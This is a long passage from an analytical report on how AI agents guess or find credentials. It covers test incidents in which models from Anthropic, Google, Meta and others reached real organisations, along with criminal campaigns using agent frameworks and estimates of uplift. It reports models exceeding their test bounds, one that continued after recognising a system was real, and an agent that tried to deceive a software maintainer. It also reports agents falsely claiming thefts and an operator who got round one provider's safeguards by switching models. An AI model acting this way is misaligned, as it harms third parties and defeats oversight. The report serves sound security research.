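### Anthropic's three organisations

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In six of them, a model got into a real organisation's systems, and four of the six involved the same organisation. All six took place in or around Irregular's test environment, and in each case Anthropic's instructions had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access.

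According to Anthropic, the models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and entry points that asked for no login. But only some of the credentials involved were guessed or exposed:

| Model | How the model obtained credentials | What it did next |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs against one organisation | Extracted them after exploiting weaknesses in the organisation's systems | Reached a database with several hundred rows of real data, and continued after recognising that the system was real |
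| Claude Mythos 5 | Stole them from a security company whose scanner ran a malicious software package the model had published | Used them to go further into the company's systems, still treating everything as a simulation |
| An internal research model | Read them on an exposed debug page, which shows programmers the inner workings of an application | Stopped after concluding that the target was real |

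Of Anthropic's three incidents, only the internal model's clearly involved an exposed credential, and that model also used SQL injection. The weak passwords most likely belong to the Opus 4.7 incident, since Anthropic describes other methods for the other two, but it doesn't say whether the model guessed them or in how many tries. Mythos 5 got its credentials through an attack with malicious software, so its case provides no evidence about guessing or searching public sources.

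In the Opus 4.7 case, the fictional company also shared its name with an active website, and the model turned to that site after having trouble reaching its simulated target. The internal model looked elsewhere for the same reason and scanned about 9,000 targets before it got into one. In both cases, a fault in the exercise gave the model a reason to look outside it.

Anthropic had switched off the filters that block misuse in its public products, though the models still had their ordinary safety training. Anthropic says the filters would have blocked what the models did. Neither of the two organisations it had reached by the time of its first notice had detected the activity. This is consistent with intruders generally being hard to spot when they use ordinary access, but two organisations are a very small sample.

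### Meta, the UK AI Security Institute and CERT-In

Meta has disclosed the least. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Meta's statement that a model "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service" after a misconfiguration by Irregular gave it internet access. The model was reportedly Muse Spark 1.1. According to WUWM (2026), a public radio station that carried the NPR interview, Irregular said the incident was of the same nature as Anthropic's. Meta declined to give further details.

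People sometimes call a weak password a security vulnerability, and Anthropic's incidents included weak passwords. Meta's model may therefore have used a credential, but the statement gives no reason to count the incident as a case of guessing or finding one.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), by contrast, gave agents internet access deliberately. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges in July 2026, with the developers' misuse filters switched off. In ten runs, agents went beyond the test and took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

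UK AISI singles out no behaviour in which an agent guessed an outsider's password or logged in with a company's leaked key. In the closest case, one agent left public messages explaining how to reuse accounts it had made, and later agents found the messages and reused the accounts. OpenAI's report that GPT-5.6 Sol used a token that another laboratory's agent had left in public is consistent with this description. Such a token is strictly an exposed credential, but its use does not show how well agents find credentials that people have exposed by accident, because one agent had left directions for the next.

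CERT-In, India's national agency for computer security incidents, issued a warning on 15 October 2026 that focused on exposed credentials. The Hacker News' *CERT-In Warns AI Agents Accessed Sensitive Data at Indian Organizations During Testing* (2026) reports that agents under test reached live systems in India and read business records, including personal data. The agents got in with credentials and connection settings exposed in application configuration and public code repositories, and through cloud accounts with excessive permissions. None of the organisations noticed the access. The AI companies found the cases in internal reviews and reported them voluntarily.

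In some of these cases, the credential stayed exposed, and agents found it again and used it in separate operations. The finds were therefore not one-off luck, and there were more logins than leaks. CERT-In named no AI company, model or victim and gave no totals, so its cases may include some that the companies had already disclosed.

### How these companies became targets

The disclosed cases involve four AI companies and victims in several places, but they are less independent than that suggests. The Google, Anthropic and Meta incidents, and one of OpenAI's, all came from Irregular's exercises, and Irregular told Sabin that the Gemini incident had the same causes as the others. After the OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler warned that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. The later disclosures by Meta and Google mostly add results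 from the same faulty set-up.

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each describe an exercise from Irregular in which a fictional name matched that of a real company or website. None of the three has said which one. If Irregular gave them all the same exercise, the three reports could concern one poorly protected company. They would then be evidence about only that company's passwords.

A name collision is still a fairly good way to pick a research target, because it is unrelated to how well the company protects itself. The real company's weak password played no part in Irregular's choice of name, so Gemini faced a password that a real company was using, as an attacker would, rather than one planted by a task's author.

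We heard about this company only because the guess worked, so the case doesn't show how often such guesses succeed. Suppose the names Irregular invented had matched those of 20 real companies, and the models had tried passwords at all 20 but got into only one. Newspapers would still have reported one company and one guessed password, as they did in September, even though the models had failed at the other 19.

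The two companies whose credentials Gemini found in public repositories became targets in another way. Gemini found their keys before it turned to the companies, so they became targets because they had exposed them. An attacker who will take any victim could realistically work this way. If one company in a thousand had a usable key in public, an agent that could search the published code of 10,000 companies would find about ten targets. But an attacker who wanted one particular company would have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a key.

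### Three successes without a number of attempts

Anthropic's figures do not measure how often a model gets in when it tries. Dividing by all 141,006 runs makes the danger look negligible, since three organisations works out to about 0.002% and six runs to about 0.004%, or one in 23,500.

Anthropic's total covers runs in which a model *could* have reached the internet. In many of them the connection may not have worked, and in many others the model presumably stayed inside the exercise and never approached a real system. The share of runs that end in an entry is a product of three factors:

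chance of an entry per run = chance that internet access works × chance that the model then tries a real system × chance that it gets in if it tries

Only the last factor measures skill at getting in. The first describes the test's plumbing, and the second depends on the instructions, on whether the simulated target works and on what the model believes about its surroundings. Six successful runs are compatible with almost any value of the last factor, as three invented cases show:

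| Runs with working internet access | Runs that tried a real system | Successful runs | Success rate among runs that tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,410 (1% of all runs) | 28 | 6 | 21% |
| 14,101 (10%) | 1,410 | 6 | 0.4% |
| 141,006 (all) | 14,101 | 6 | 0.04% |

The rates in the first and last rows differ by a factor of 500, yet Anthropic's published figures would be the same in both. To tell the two cases apart, outsiders would need to know how many runs had a working connection and in how many the model tried to get in. Google has reported three entries by Gemini but not the total number of runs, so outsiders can't calculate even the rate per run.

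The success rate also depends on what counts as one attempt. Anthropic's internal model scanned about 9,000 targets in a single run and got into one of them. That is one success in one attempt if each run counts as an attempt, but one in about 9,000, or about 0.01%, if each target does. The rate per run is more useful for estimating whether an agent left running will eventually get in somewhere, while the rate per target is more useful to a company estimating its own risk. A scan usually examines each machine only briefly, so most of the 9,000 probably never faced a serious attack.

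The number of successes is uncertain too. Most of the victims that reviewers asked about had noticed nothing, so the known cases depend on AI companies searching their own logs. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day, too soon for people to have read all 141,006 transcripts in full. Such a search should catch a model that writes at length about attacking a real company, but it could miss one that logs in with little comment, using a key it took for part of the exercise.

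Of these tests, UK AISI's come closest to having a proper denominator, because all 122 runs had internet access and UK AISI reviewed every one. Agents went beyond the test in ten runs (8%). Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3%), and the other five models in none of their combined 44. A figure that pooled all the models, as Anthropic's total does, would hide differences of that size.

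The 8% figure measures how often agents went out of bounds, not how often they gained access. UK AISI warns that faulty instructions led some agents to believe the task could not be solved within its limits, which may have raised the rate. The ten runs were also not fully independent, because later agents could use what earlier ones had left behind.

Only one publicly described entry, by Gemini, clearly began with a guessed password, though Anthropic's weak passwords may be a second case. Exposed credentials account for the other two companies Gemini entered, three or all four of OpenAI's accounts, Anthropic's debug page and the Indian cases. Guessing theory predicts roughly this pattern, because an exposed key works on the first try while most guesses fail. But if models tried passwords on only a few logins and searched repositories in thousands of runs, the same pattern would appear even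 if guessing were more reliable.

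## Observed attacks by people who use agents

Criminals and state-linked groups now send agents into other people's systems on purpose, whereas the models that entered real companies' systems during tests did so by accident. Defenders learn of these attacks by running decoy servers, finding attackers' servers left open to the public, reading the logs of AI services or investigating break-ins. Each method works well for some attacks but misses others entirely.

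### Six hundred firewalls

Attackers' clearest success with weak passwords was in early 2026. Between 11 January and 18 February, a Russian-speaking criminal or small group got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries, according to *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), published by Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS. A firewall controls the traffic between a company's network and the internet. The attacker looked for firewalls whose management page was open to the internet and tried commonly reused credentials on them. AWS did not see the attacker exploit any flaw in the devices. The logins had weak passwords and required no second factor.

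The attacker got into about 15 firewalls a day. AWS doesn't say how many firewalls kept the attacker out, so the 600 can't be turned into a success rate. "Commonly reused credentials" could mean either popular passwords or passwords leaked from other services. If it means leaked passwords, some of the break-ins were credential stuffing, not guessing.

The attacker used at least two commercial language models to write tools, plan attacks and suggest next steps. AWS doesn't describe a model choosing the passwords. The case is therefore better evidence of how widely a person of modest skill can attack with a model's help than of how well an agent guesses passwords.

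Each firewall's configuration file contained administrators' passwords and recoverable passwords for remote access, which the attacker used to enter the network behind it. In at least one network, the most powerful account had a password that was either weak or the same as one in the firewall's file. The attacker was much less successful at exploiting software flaws, failing at most things beyond the simplest automated attacks and moving on when a network was well protected. AWS could see these failures because the attacker had left plans, notes and victims' files on a public server.

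### Thirty thousand guesses at a university

In another Amazon investigation, agents failed to guess credentials but succeeded by exploiting a software flaw. The attackers used Cairn, an open-source program that runs several agents together, against universities in East Asia in September 2026. They gave it lists of addresses and told it to take control of the machines at those addresses. Amazon found the Cairn server on the internet with no login required and reconstructed about 48 hours of activity from the server's stored data.

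IBTimes UK's *Root Access in 11 Minutes* reports that the agents spent more than six hours on one university's server. They identified about 80 usernames and tried over 30,000 credential combinations, none of which worked. Elsewhere in the operation, they found a previously unknown flaw in a medical-imaging program. About 11 minutes after they started mapping the program's functions, they could write files to its server.

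The failed attempt is unusually informative because we know roughly how many guesses the agents made. They tried about 30,000 combinations and opened no accounts. Spread evenly, that would be about 375 guesses per username, nearly four times NIST's cap. By comparison, Bonneau's Yahoo figures imply that making only the ten best guesses on each of 80 independent consumer accounts would open at least one about 77% of the time (1 − 0.982⁸⁰).

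The guesses may have failed because people with accounts on a research server choose better passwords than Yahoo's users did. Some of the 80 names may not have belonged to real accounts, or the server may have stopped accepting passwords after a few failures. One server is too little evidence to judge agents' guessing in general, but the case shows that a long list of guesses can fail completely while the same software gets in by another method.

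### Keys that anyone could read

Many of the reports from autumn 2026 concern ARTEX, a free program for testing network security. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns*, its developer released it in July 2026 and took the original down in October after attackers misused it, though copies still circulate. The operator enters a target and a goal. A planning agent divides the goal into tasks, and worker agents carry them out with whichever external language model the operator has connected.

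Microsoft disclosed the most complete example of an agent using an exposed credential. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026) describes how an agent running on ARTEX searched public GitHub, found a secret that a program used to identify itself, and logged in as that program. Five minutes after starting the search, the agent was taking data from the cloud service where the victim kept its keys and passwords. When one batch of requests failed because they used the wrong version of an interface, the agent corrected the mistake in about 28 seconds without human help.

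Finding keys quickly doesn't require an agent. Researchers at Stony Brook University planted cloud keys in public software packages, and bots first used them after a median of 51 seconds, according to Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026). Microsoft's case stands out because the agent went from finding the key to taking data, and fixed its own error on the way.

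An agent may find credentials even when its operator doesn't ask for them. GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked credentials, ran ARTEX on a simulated repository with nine planted credentials. In every run where the agent investigated, it found eight of them, including runs whose instructions asked only for a general security assessment. One of the eight was a key that had been in only one version of the repository before it was deleted. The model then declined to use the credentials, so the test did not measure whether the agent could log in with them.

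In an intrusion that the cloud-security company Sysdig investigated, the attacker got in with valid test credentials from the victim's public storage. HotHardware's *AWS Cloud Breach Achieved Admin Access In Record Time* reports that the attacker had full administrator control in under ten minutes, but started using language models after obtaining the credentials. If so, the case shows what a model can do with an exposed credential, not that it can find one. Sysdig inferred the use of AI partly from odd mistakes, such as attempts to enter cloud accounts whose numbers didn't exist.

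### What Amazon's decoys captured

Amazon's MadPot is a network of decoy servers that imitate software attackers often target. CJ Moses, a security chief at Amazon, writes that between 3 October and 5 November 2026 the decoys captured requests from ARTEX agents, and that these requests included the agents' operating memory.

According to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*, the decoys looked like services that give access to language models. This probably explains why Amazon learned so much. An agent program typically sends a model its instructions and recent history with every request, so a fake model service would receive them.

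In the main campaign, the agents looked for AI applications on the internet, extracted the API keys stored in them, tested the keys and added the working ones to a shared pool. The next searches used language models accessed with the stolen keys. The operators told the agents to work through countries in a fixed order, to prefer companies' live websites to personal projects, and to grade each credential by whether it worked and what it gave access to.

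Columbus Post reports that the agents tried default administrator passwords, looked for installations that nobody had finished setting up, read exposed configuration files and exploited known software flaws. They also searched GitHub, software packages and other public sources for keys they could get without breaking into a system. Press accounts of the campaign don't give the number of keys found by each method.

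The agents' records named hundreds of targets, but Amazon cautions that not all of them were necessarily victims. It could not verify what the agents claimed to have done on systems it did not monitor, so the evidence for results beyond the decoys is largely the agents' own notes. The records are good evidence of what the operators wanted and how they organised the work.

AWS described a different encounter on 3 December. One of its decoys posed as a server that offers tools to AI programs, and one of the tools gave out fake cloud credentials. Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026) reports that an agent picked out this tool in 348 milliseconds, tested the credentials within ten seconds and then performed 94 actions in under 13 minutes. AWS has moderate confidence that the agent was acting autonomously. Because AWS had planted the credentials, the encounter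 shows only how quickly an agent can recognise and use them.

### Two weeks at Perplexity

In December 2026, the AI company Perplexity disclosed that an agent had attacked it about a month earlier. The agent, running on Cairn, was looking for cloud credentials that would let its operator use two of the newest language models at someone else's expense. It searched public repositories, including old versions of files, and unpacked published software. It also probed Perplexity's own systems for two weeks, but it found no keys.

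At one point the agent sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026). Perplexity's chief executive said the requests covered 28,000 guessed routes, meaning addresses of functions that might exist on its servers. Counting them as failed logins would greatly exaggerate the amount of credential guessing, because the agent was guessing addresses rather than passwords. The agent also made 3,681 attempts to find configuration and credential files in cloud storage.

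Perplexity limited how many requests each account could make, but the agent signed up for a new account whenever it hit the limit. It used more than 40 accounts and about 290 relay addresses. A limit on failed logins is harder to evade this way, because an attacker who wants to enter an employee's account can't replace it with a new one.

Perplexity says that the agent got no access to internal services, private customer data or secrets. Perplexity is the main source for that claim, and it has an interest in publicising an attack that it stopped. But an exposed server belonging to the operation held more than 10,000 files and material on two other companies, and the attackers reportedly obtained cloud credentials from those companies, whose names are not public.

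### Break-ins counted without their methods

Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, found about two dozen Cairn control panels that attackers had left open. From around 2 October 2026, he could watch the attackers' agents at work. The busiest operator, a Chinese speaker, was attacking online shops in four countries. This operator had started on 25 September with instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters.

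The Business Times' *AI agents targeted 1,200 websites and compromised more than 100* reports that by mid-October this operator's agents had tried more than 1,200 sites and broken into those of more than 100 companies. A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours. Fagerland estimated that the campaign had used about $5,000 of language-model time, or roughly $50 per successful break-in. The cost per site tried was about $4. These figures exclude the operator's time and any servers or relays.

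The time each break-in took mattered little to the operator because the agents could work on many sites at once. A hundred break-ins of 23 hours each add up to 2,300 hours, but the campaign had been running for only about 500. On average, the agents must have been working on four or five of the successful break-ins at a time, in addition to the attempts that failed.

The agents' success rate of about 8% (100 of 1,200) covers a mix of methods, so it doesn't measure how often they succeeded by guessing or finding credentials. The one break-in that the article describes in detail relied on a software flaw. The agents found a control panel connected to a large company, discovered a weakness in how it handled data and, after hours of trial and error, reported that they had made the server run their commands. They may have used credentials to get into most of the 100 sites or very few of them.

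Four victims, among them the farm-equipment maker Deere and the appliance company SharkNinja, acknowledged an incident to Reuters, which first reported the story. SharkNinja said the affected site held only product support information. Most of the others didn't reply, so the evidence for them is what the attacker's control panel recorded. Reuters could not determine how much data the attacker took. A hundred entries may therefore include many sites of little value.

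The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* cites a claim by the security company CrowdStrike that a Chinese group used ARTEX to breach about 140 targets in 11 days, but does not say how many of the breaches involved a password or key.

Some figures also become exaggerated as people repeat them. In one campaign, attackers compromised a backup service and used its applications' identities to try to log in to the Microsoft systems of more than 2,250 customers. The Vanguard USA writes that the attack "gave access to" these customers, but IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* explains that the figure counts attempts, not confirmed breaches. The difference is especially important for credentials, because an agent can try a stolen one on thousands of accounts with very little effort.

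The FBI said in an alert on 13 November that attackers had used ARTEX since at least August and that some had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Cybernews notes that the alert summarised 11 earlier reports and described no new incidents, so adding its cases to those reported by the companies it drew on would count some attacks twice.

### When the agents' successes were worth little

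Researchers at the security company Check Point got an inside view of ten ARTEX operations whose databases were open to anyone. They could compare what the agents had collected with what proved usable, which makes their findings a useful check on the large numbers elsewhere. Spider's Web's *Program sam szuka otwartych drzwi w internecie* (2026) and IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) describe three of the campaigns:

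| What the operator wanted | What the agents reported or collected | What was usable |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates for signing iPhone apps | More than 300, with their passwords | 3 |
| Logins for accounts in a Chinese mobile game | More than 190,000 sets | About 6,000, estimated from a sample |
| Cryptocurrency | 230 security findings | No money |

The certificate campaign ran for about two weeks against ten services that distribute unofficial iPhone apps. It cost $700 to $1,500 in language-model time, or about $2 to $5 per certificate and $230 to $500 per usable certificate. Someone who saw only how many certificates the agents collected would have overestimated the attack's productivity by a factor of about 100.

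The game logins came partly from an old mistake, as some of the websites that handled the trade in accounts kept sensitive data in files that anyone could open over the internet. About 3.3% of the logins in Check Point's sample still worked. A count of stolen logins includes old passwords that their owners have since changed. Even so, 6,000 working accounts is a large result for five days' work on 13 websites.

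In the cryptocurrency campaign, the agents sometimes reported thefts that hadn't happened. They treated a successful response from a server as proof of theft, but a server may send one simply because it understood the request, without moving any funds. The agents produced 400,791 messages in pursuit of 292 objectives, and the operator earned nothing. Although these claims of theft were false, some of the security problems the agents found were real.

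An agent can check that a credential works more easily than it can check most of its other claims, because it can try to log in. The ARTEX agents in Amazon's records tested stolen API keys this way before adding them to the pool. A successful login proves that the credential is valid, but not that the account holds anything of value.

An attacker's possession of a valid, powerful token isn't proof that they got any data. Columbus Post reports that the internet company Cloudflare investigated an attacker who held a token for a whole account. The attacker made about 400 requests to copy databases within an hour, but Cloudflare did not confirm that any of them returned data.

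### Attackers who leave no logs

Open control panels are the best source on failed attacks, because they record attempts that victims may never notice or report, but they are a poor source on careful attackers. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) counts 1,608 live ARTEX systems reachable from the internet, and only ten of the systems it found had exposed their full databases. Many more probably run behind firewalls. Operators who forget to protect a database may also be worse at choosing targets or checking results, so the ten may understate what skilled attackers achieve with the same program. Not all 1,608 systems belong to criminals, since companies can use ARTEX to test their own networks.

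Researchers at Cisco Talos depend on similar carelessness by attackers. They study the logs that coding agents such as Claude Code leave on the computers where attackers run them. Their collection misses attackers who delete these logs or never let anyone else access the computer.

Decoys work even when attackers are careful with their files, but they mostly attract people who attack any system they find. Someone targeting one particular company has little reason to touch a decoy elsewhere. Decoys also can't be used to measure how well agents guess the passwords that real employees choose, because no employee uses a decoy.

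Companies that run language models can see the instructions attackers give and the results that come back, which is some of the evidence that other sources lack. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to automate collecting credentials and entering networks, potentially affecting at least 17 organisations within a month. That November, it exposed a state-linked operation that used Claude to attack several targets at once. CrowdStrike's *To Stop AI-Powered Adversaries, Defenders Must Fight Fire with Fire* (2025) describes that operation as automating how the attackers searched for information, exploited flaws and moved through victims' networks.

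A company can monitor only its own models. In the ARTEX databases that Check Point read, safeguards interfered with an attack only while the operator was using Anthropic's Opus 5.5. The operator then switched to more permissive Chinese models, after which Anthropic could no longer see what the agents were doing.

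## From a test result to an estimate of threat

If an agent finds 60% of the credentials planted in a benchmark, its chance of getting into a real company's systems still depends on how often real companies have a credential to find and on what happens when the agent tries to use it. How much the agent adds to the threat also depends on what attackers could do without it.

### Five factors

The expected number of intrusions can be written as a product:

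intrusions = targets × share with a findable or guessable credential × share of those credentials the attacker finds × share where no second factor stops the login × share where nobody blocks or notices the attacker

The table applies this product to 1,000 targets, using invented numbers. It compares the agent with an ordinary scanner, a program that searches published code for strings that look like keys and tries a fixed list of common passwords.

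| Step | Invented share | Left for the agent | Left for the scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | – | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Have a findable or guessable credential | 5% | 50 | 50 |
| Attacker finds it | 60% for the agent, 40% for the scanner | 30 | 20 |
| No second factor stops the login | 50% | 15 | 10 |
| Nobody blocks or notices the attacker | 80% | 12 | 8 |

Out of 1,000 companies, the agent gets into 12 and the scanner into 8, so the uplift for an attacker who already had the scanner is 4 intrusions. In a test with a planted credential at every target and no second factors or defenders, the agent's success rate would be 60%.

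Each share applies only to the targets that remain after the previous step, so general averages are risky. A company that publishes a working key is probably careless about second factors too. If half of all companies lack a second factor, but 80% of those with a findable credential lack one, the agent gets into 19 companies instead of 12. For keys that programs use, which often have no second factor, the share may be close to 100%. At 100%, the agent would get into 24 companies and the scanner into 16, which is double the uplift at 50%.

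For passwords, the second and third factors are hard to separate, because whether a password counts as guessable depends on how many guesses the login allows. It is simpler to replace both with the chance of success within b guesses.

The uplift also depends on what the agent is compared with. A skilled person might find 90% of the credentials but have time for only 20 targets, which gives about 0.4 intrusions. The agent's main advantage over that person is the number of targets it can cover, which a benchmark score doesn't reflect. An attacker can also run the agent and the scanner together. The scanner adds nothing if the agent finds everything it does, but if their finds are independent, the two together find 76% of the credentials and get into about 15 companies. A test that reports only totals can't distinguish these cases.

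### Credentials in public code

*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (GitGuardian, 2026) has the most detailed figures on the second factor. It counts 28.65 million new credentials in public GitHub code in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. A large number is good for GitGuardian's business, but the company filtered out likely false alarms and recounted earlier years with the same method.

Many of these credentials don't work. Where GitGuardian reports a check, roughly a tenth did:

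- 8.8% of those in public configuration files that connect language models to outside tools
- 12% of those in companies' own code servers, and 15% of those in their stores of packaged software, where the owners had left these open to the internet by mistake
- at least 11% of those that a malicious program had collected from developers' machines

If 10% of the 28.65 million credentials worked, about 2.9 million from a single year would be usable. GitGuardian estimates that about a tenth of working credentials give access to little of value, and many others presumably belong to hobbyists.

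The share of companies affected is harder to estimate. GitGuardian found at least one credential in 5.6% of the public repositories it monitored. That figure is close to the example's 5% only by coincidence, because it is a rate per repository and a company may have no public repositories or hundreds. Suppose a company has 20, each has a 5.6% chance of containing a credential, and one in ten of these credentials works. If the repositories are independent, the company has about an 11% chance of exposing at least one working credential (1 − 0.9944²⁰). With five repositories, the chance is about 3%. The invented 5% is plausible, but so are figures several times higher or lower.

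Some leaks come from outside the company. GitGuardian attributes 1,834 critical or highly sensitive leaks to developers linked to 13 consulting firms, and estimates that the leaks may have affected 1,203 of the firms' customers. These leaks are sometimes in consultants' personal repositories, so a scan of the customer's own repositories would miss them. An agent might do better than an ordinary scanner here if it can work out from the code which customer the consultant was working for.

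Exposed credentials also last a long time. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested credentials it had confirmed were working in 2022, and more than 64% still worked. This figure excludes credentials that were already invalid in 2022, so it doesn't apply to all leaked credentials. Of the working credentials GitGuardian found in 2025, 77% still worked. The two sets of credentials are different, but the small gap between the percentages suggests that owners who revoke keys mostly do so within the first year, and that keys that remain valid after that often stay valid for several more years.

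### What breach statistics measure

Security companies also publish yearly figures on how attackers got in. The best known come from Verizon, which sells network and security services and combines its own data with data from police forces, investigators and others. According to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), 31% of breaches began with a software flaw. Flaws overtook stolen credentials for the first time in the 19 years of Verizon's report.

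Descope, which sells login software, interprets Verizon's data in more detail. SecurityWeek reports figures from Mandiant, the Google business that investigates break-ins. Help Net Security's *One stolen credential is all it takes to compromise everything* (2026) covers more than 750 investigations by Palo Alto Networks, which sells both security products and investigations.

| Whose cases | What the figure counts | Share of cases |
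|---|---|---|
| Mandiant, from SecurityWeek | Stolen credentials as the way in | 9% |
| Verizon, from Descope | Credential abuse as the first step | 13% |
| Verizon, from Descope | Credential abuse at any stage | 39% |
| Palo Alto Networks, from Help Net Security | Phishing, stolen credentials, brute force and insiders as the way in | 65% |

Much of the range from 9% to 65% comes from differing definitions. Verizon's figure for credential abuse as the first step of an attack fell from 22% to 13% in a year, partly because Verizon added a category for attackers who trick people with an invented story. Under the previous year's method, the new figure would have been 16%. None of the four figures separates guessed passwords or publicly exposed keys from passwords that malware stole from employees' computers.

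These are also shares of actual breaches, whereas the product requires the chance that a company suffers one. If 5% of companies have a breach in a given year, Verizon's 13% would mean 6.5 breaches per 1,000 companies that began with credential abuse, counting all attackers. An estimate that a single agent would get into 12 per 1,000 would then look too high, unless most such intrusions go unnoticed or the agent reaches far more companies than attackers do now.

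The figures are best read as a baseline from before agents were widely used. Verizon's data cover November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Google's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) says that Mandiant's researchers don't consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI.

Some of Verizon's other findings bear more directly on the product. Descope reports that in the median organisation, 4% of users had a password that already appeared in breach data. In a company of 200, that would be eight people, but an attacker couldn't necessarily guess their passwords. Lists of breached passwords have hundreds of millions of entries, far more than anyone could try on a login that limits attempts.

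Descope reports that 37% of organisations had an administrator account on a rented cloud service with the second factor switched off. So the 50% in the example is not absurd, but an attacker benefits only if they get that particular account's credential. Among suppliers and other outside partners, only 23% had fully fixed the gaps in their second factors, and half of the problems with weak passwords and permissions stayed open for almost eight months.

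There is little evidence on the last factor, the share of attackers whom nobody blocks or notices. Google reports that attackers in Mandiant's 2025 cases spent a median of 14 days inside a network before anyone discovered them. In Microsoft's ARTEX case, the agent was taking data five minutes after it began searching for a key. A company that noticed such an intruder within a day would be far quicker than the median, but still too late to stop it from taking data.

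### People with chatbots and agents on their own

A more direct way to measure uplift is to give some people a model and others none. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) did this at the research institute RAND in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a study commissioned by UK AISI. Between September 2025 and January 2026, they randomly assigned 157 people to work with or without AI. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants attempted three complete attacks that involved network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws.

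Most differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among people with technical backgrounds. Novices gained most on the first questions, so the chatbot may have helped them more with getting started than with carrying out the attack. Those who finished were 2.2 times as fast with AI, but this difference was not significant either.

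A trial with 40 novices in each group can miss a substantial effect. If about half of them completed the attack, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 22 percentage points, so an 18-point gain would fall within it.

In June 2026 RAND published a follow-up with very different results, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code running on Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple instructions that required no real security knowledge and stepped in only when a process got stuck. In the earlier trial, people with eight hours and a chatbot failed the harder challenges.

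No group of novices received the agent in the follow-up, so it was not a second randomised trial. The comparison is still fairly convincing for the harder challenges. Hardly anyone had completed them before, so almost all of the agent's success rate is a gain for a novice who can install Claude Code and type a request. But RAND changed both the models and how much they could do by themselves, so we can't tell how much of the change came from each.

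One model also used progress that a different model had made on the same target, which saved it time and money. Sperisen and colleagues take this to suggest that agents could exploit systems whose owners have only partly cleaned up after an earlier attack. It also means that at least one of the cheap, fast solutions relied partly on another model's work.

The RAND studies cover attacks in general, so neither gives a number for guessing or finding credentials. They also use a person without AI as the baseline. Someone who couldn't attack anything before would gain all 12 intrusions in the example, while a criminal who already runs a scanner would gain 4.

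Competitions provide larger samples but less reliable comparisons. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a 72-hour contest in which 120 teams with AI agents completed significantly more challenges than 958 human teams. Teams were not randomly assigned to use agents, so stronger teams may have been more likely to enter with one. The contest also ran on the platform of Hack The Box, which sells security training.

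Randomised trials are slow. RAND's trial ended in January, and by April newer models had overtaken its main result. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on RAND's interviews with 16 practitioners about such problems. Emerging solutions include standard sets of tasks and test systems with fixed versions, which make it easier to repeat an old trial with a new model.

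### Do these intrusions only expose bad habits?

After the Gemini incident, a commentary in SC Media argued that the case "was never really an AI story" and called the model a mirror that shows companies their existing weaknesses.

This explains well why the logins worked, but not how often such weaknesses lead to an intrusion, which depends on how many attackers are looking. Suppose that a leaked key stays valid for four years and that each year there is a 5% chance that an attacker finds and uses it. The chance over the four years is about 19% (1 − 0.95⁴). If cheap agents raise the yearly chance to 30%, the four-year chance rises to 76%, so the same mistake is about four times as likely to lead to an intrusion. The Cairn campaign against online shops cost about $4 per site tried, and at that price attackers can afford to search companies that no person would have spent an hour on.

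It is uncertain whether agents raise the chance that much. For some keys they hardly can, because bots already use newly published cloud keys within a minute or so. GitGuardian's software found its 28.65 million credentials mostly by matching known patterns and used machine learning to sort out the rest, so attackers don't need an agent to search public code on a large scale.

But the keys that still work after four years suggest that existing bots leave many credentials unexploited. If an attacker had used one of these keys conspicuously, its owner would probably have revoked it. Some may give access to nothing worth stealing, attackers may be using others quietly, and others may be hard to use without understanding the code around them. About 45% of the credentials in GitGuardian's count are passwords and other strings without a format that identifies the service they belong to. An agent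 that can read the surrounding code might be able to identify the service. In Carlini and colleagues' search of the Enron emails, a language model found about twice as many passwords as a conventional scanner. If the same ratio held in the example, the scanner's share would fall to 30% and its intrusions to 6, so the uplift would be 6 instead of 4.

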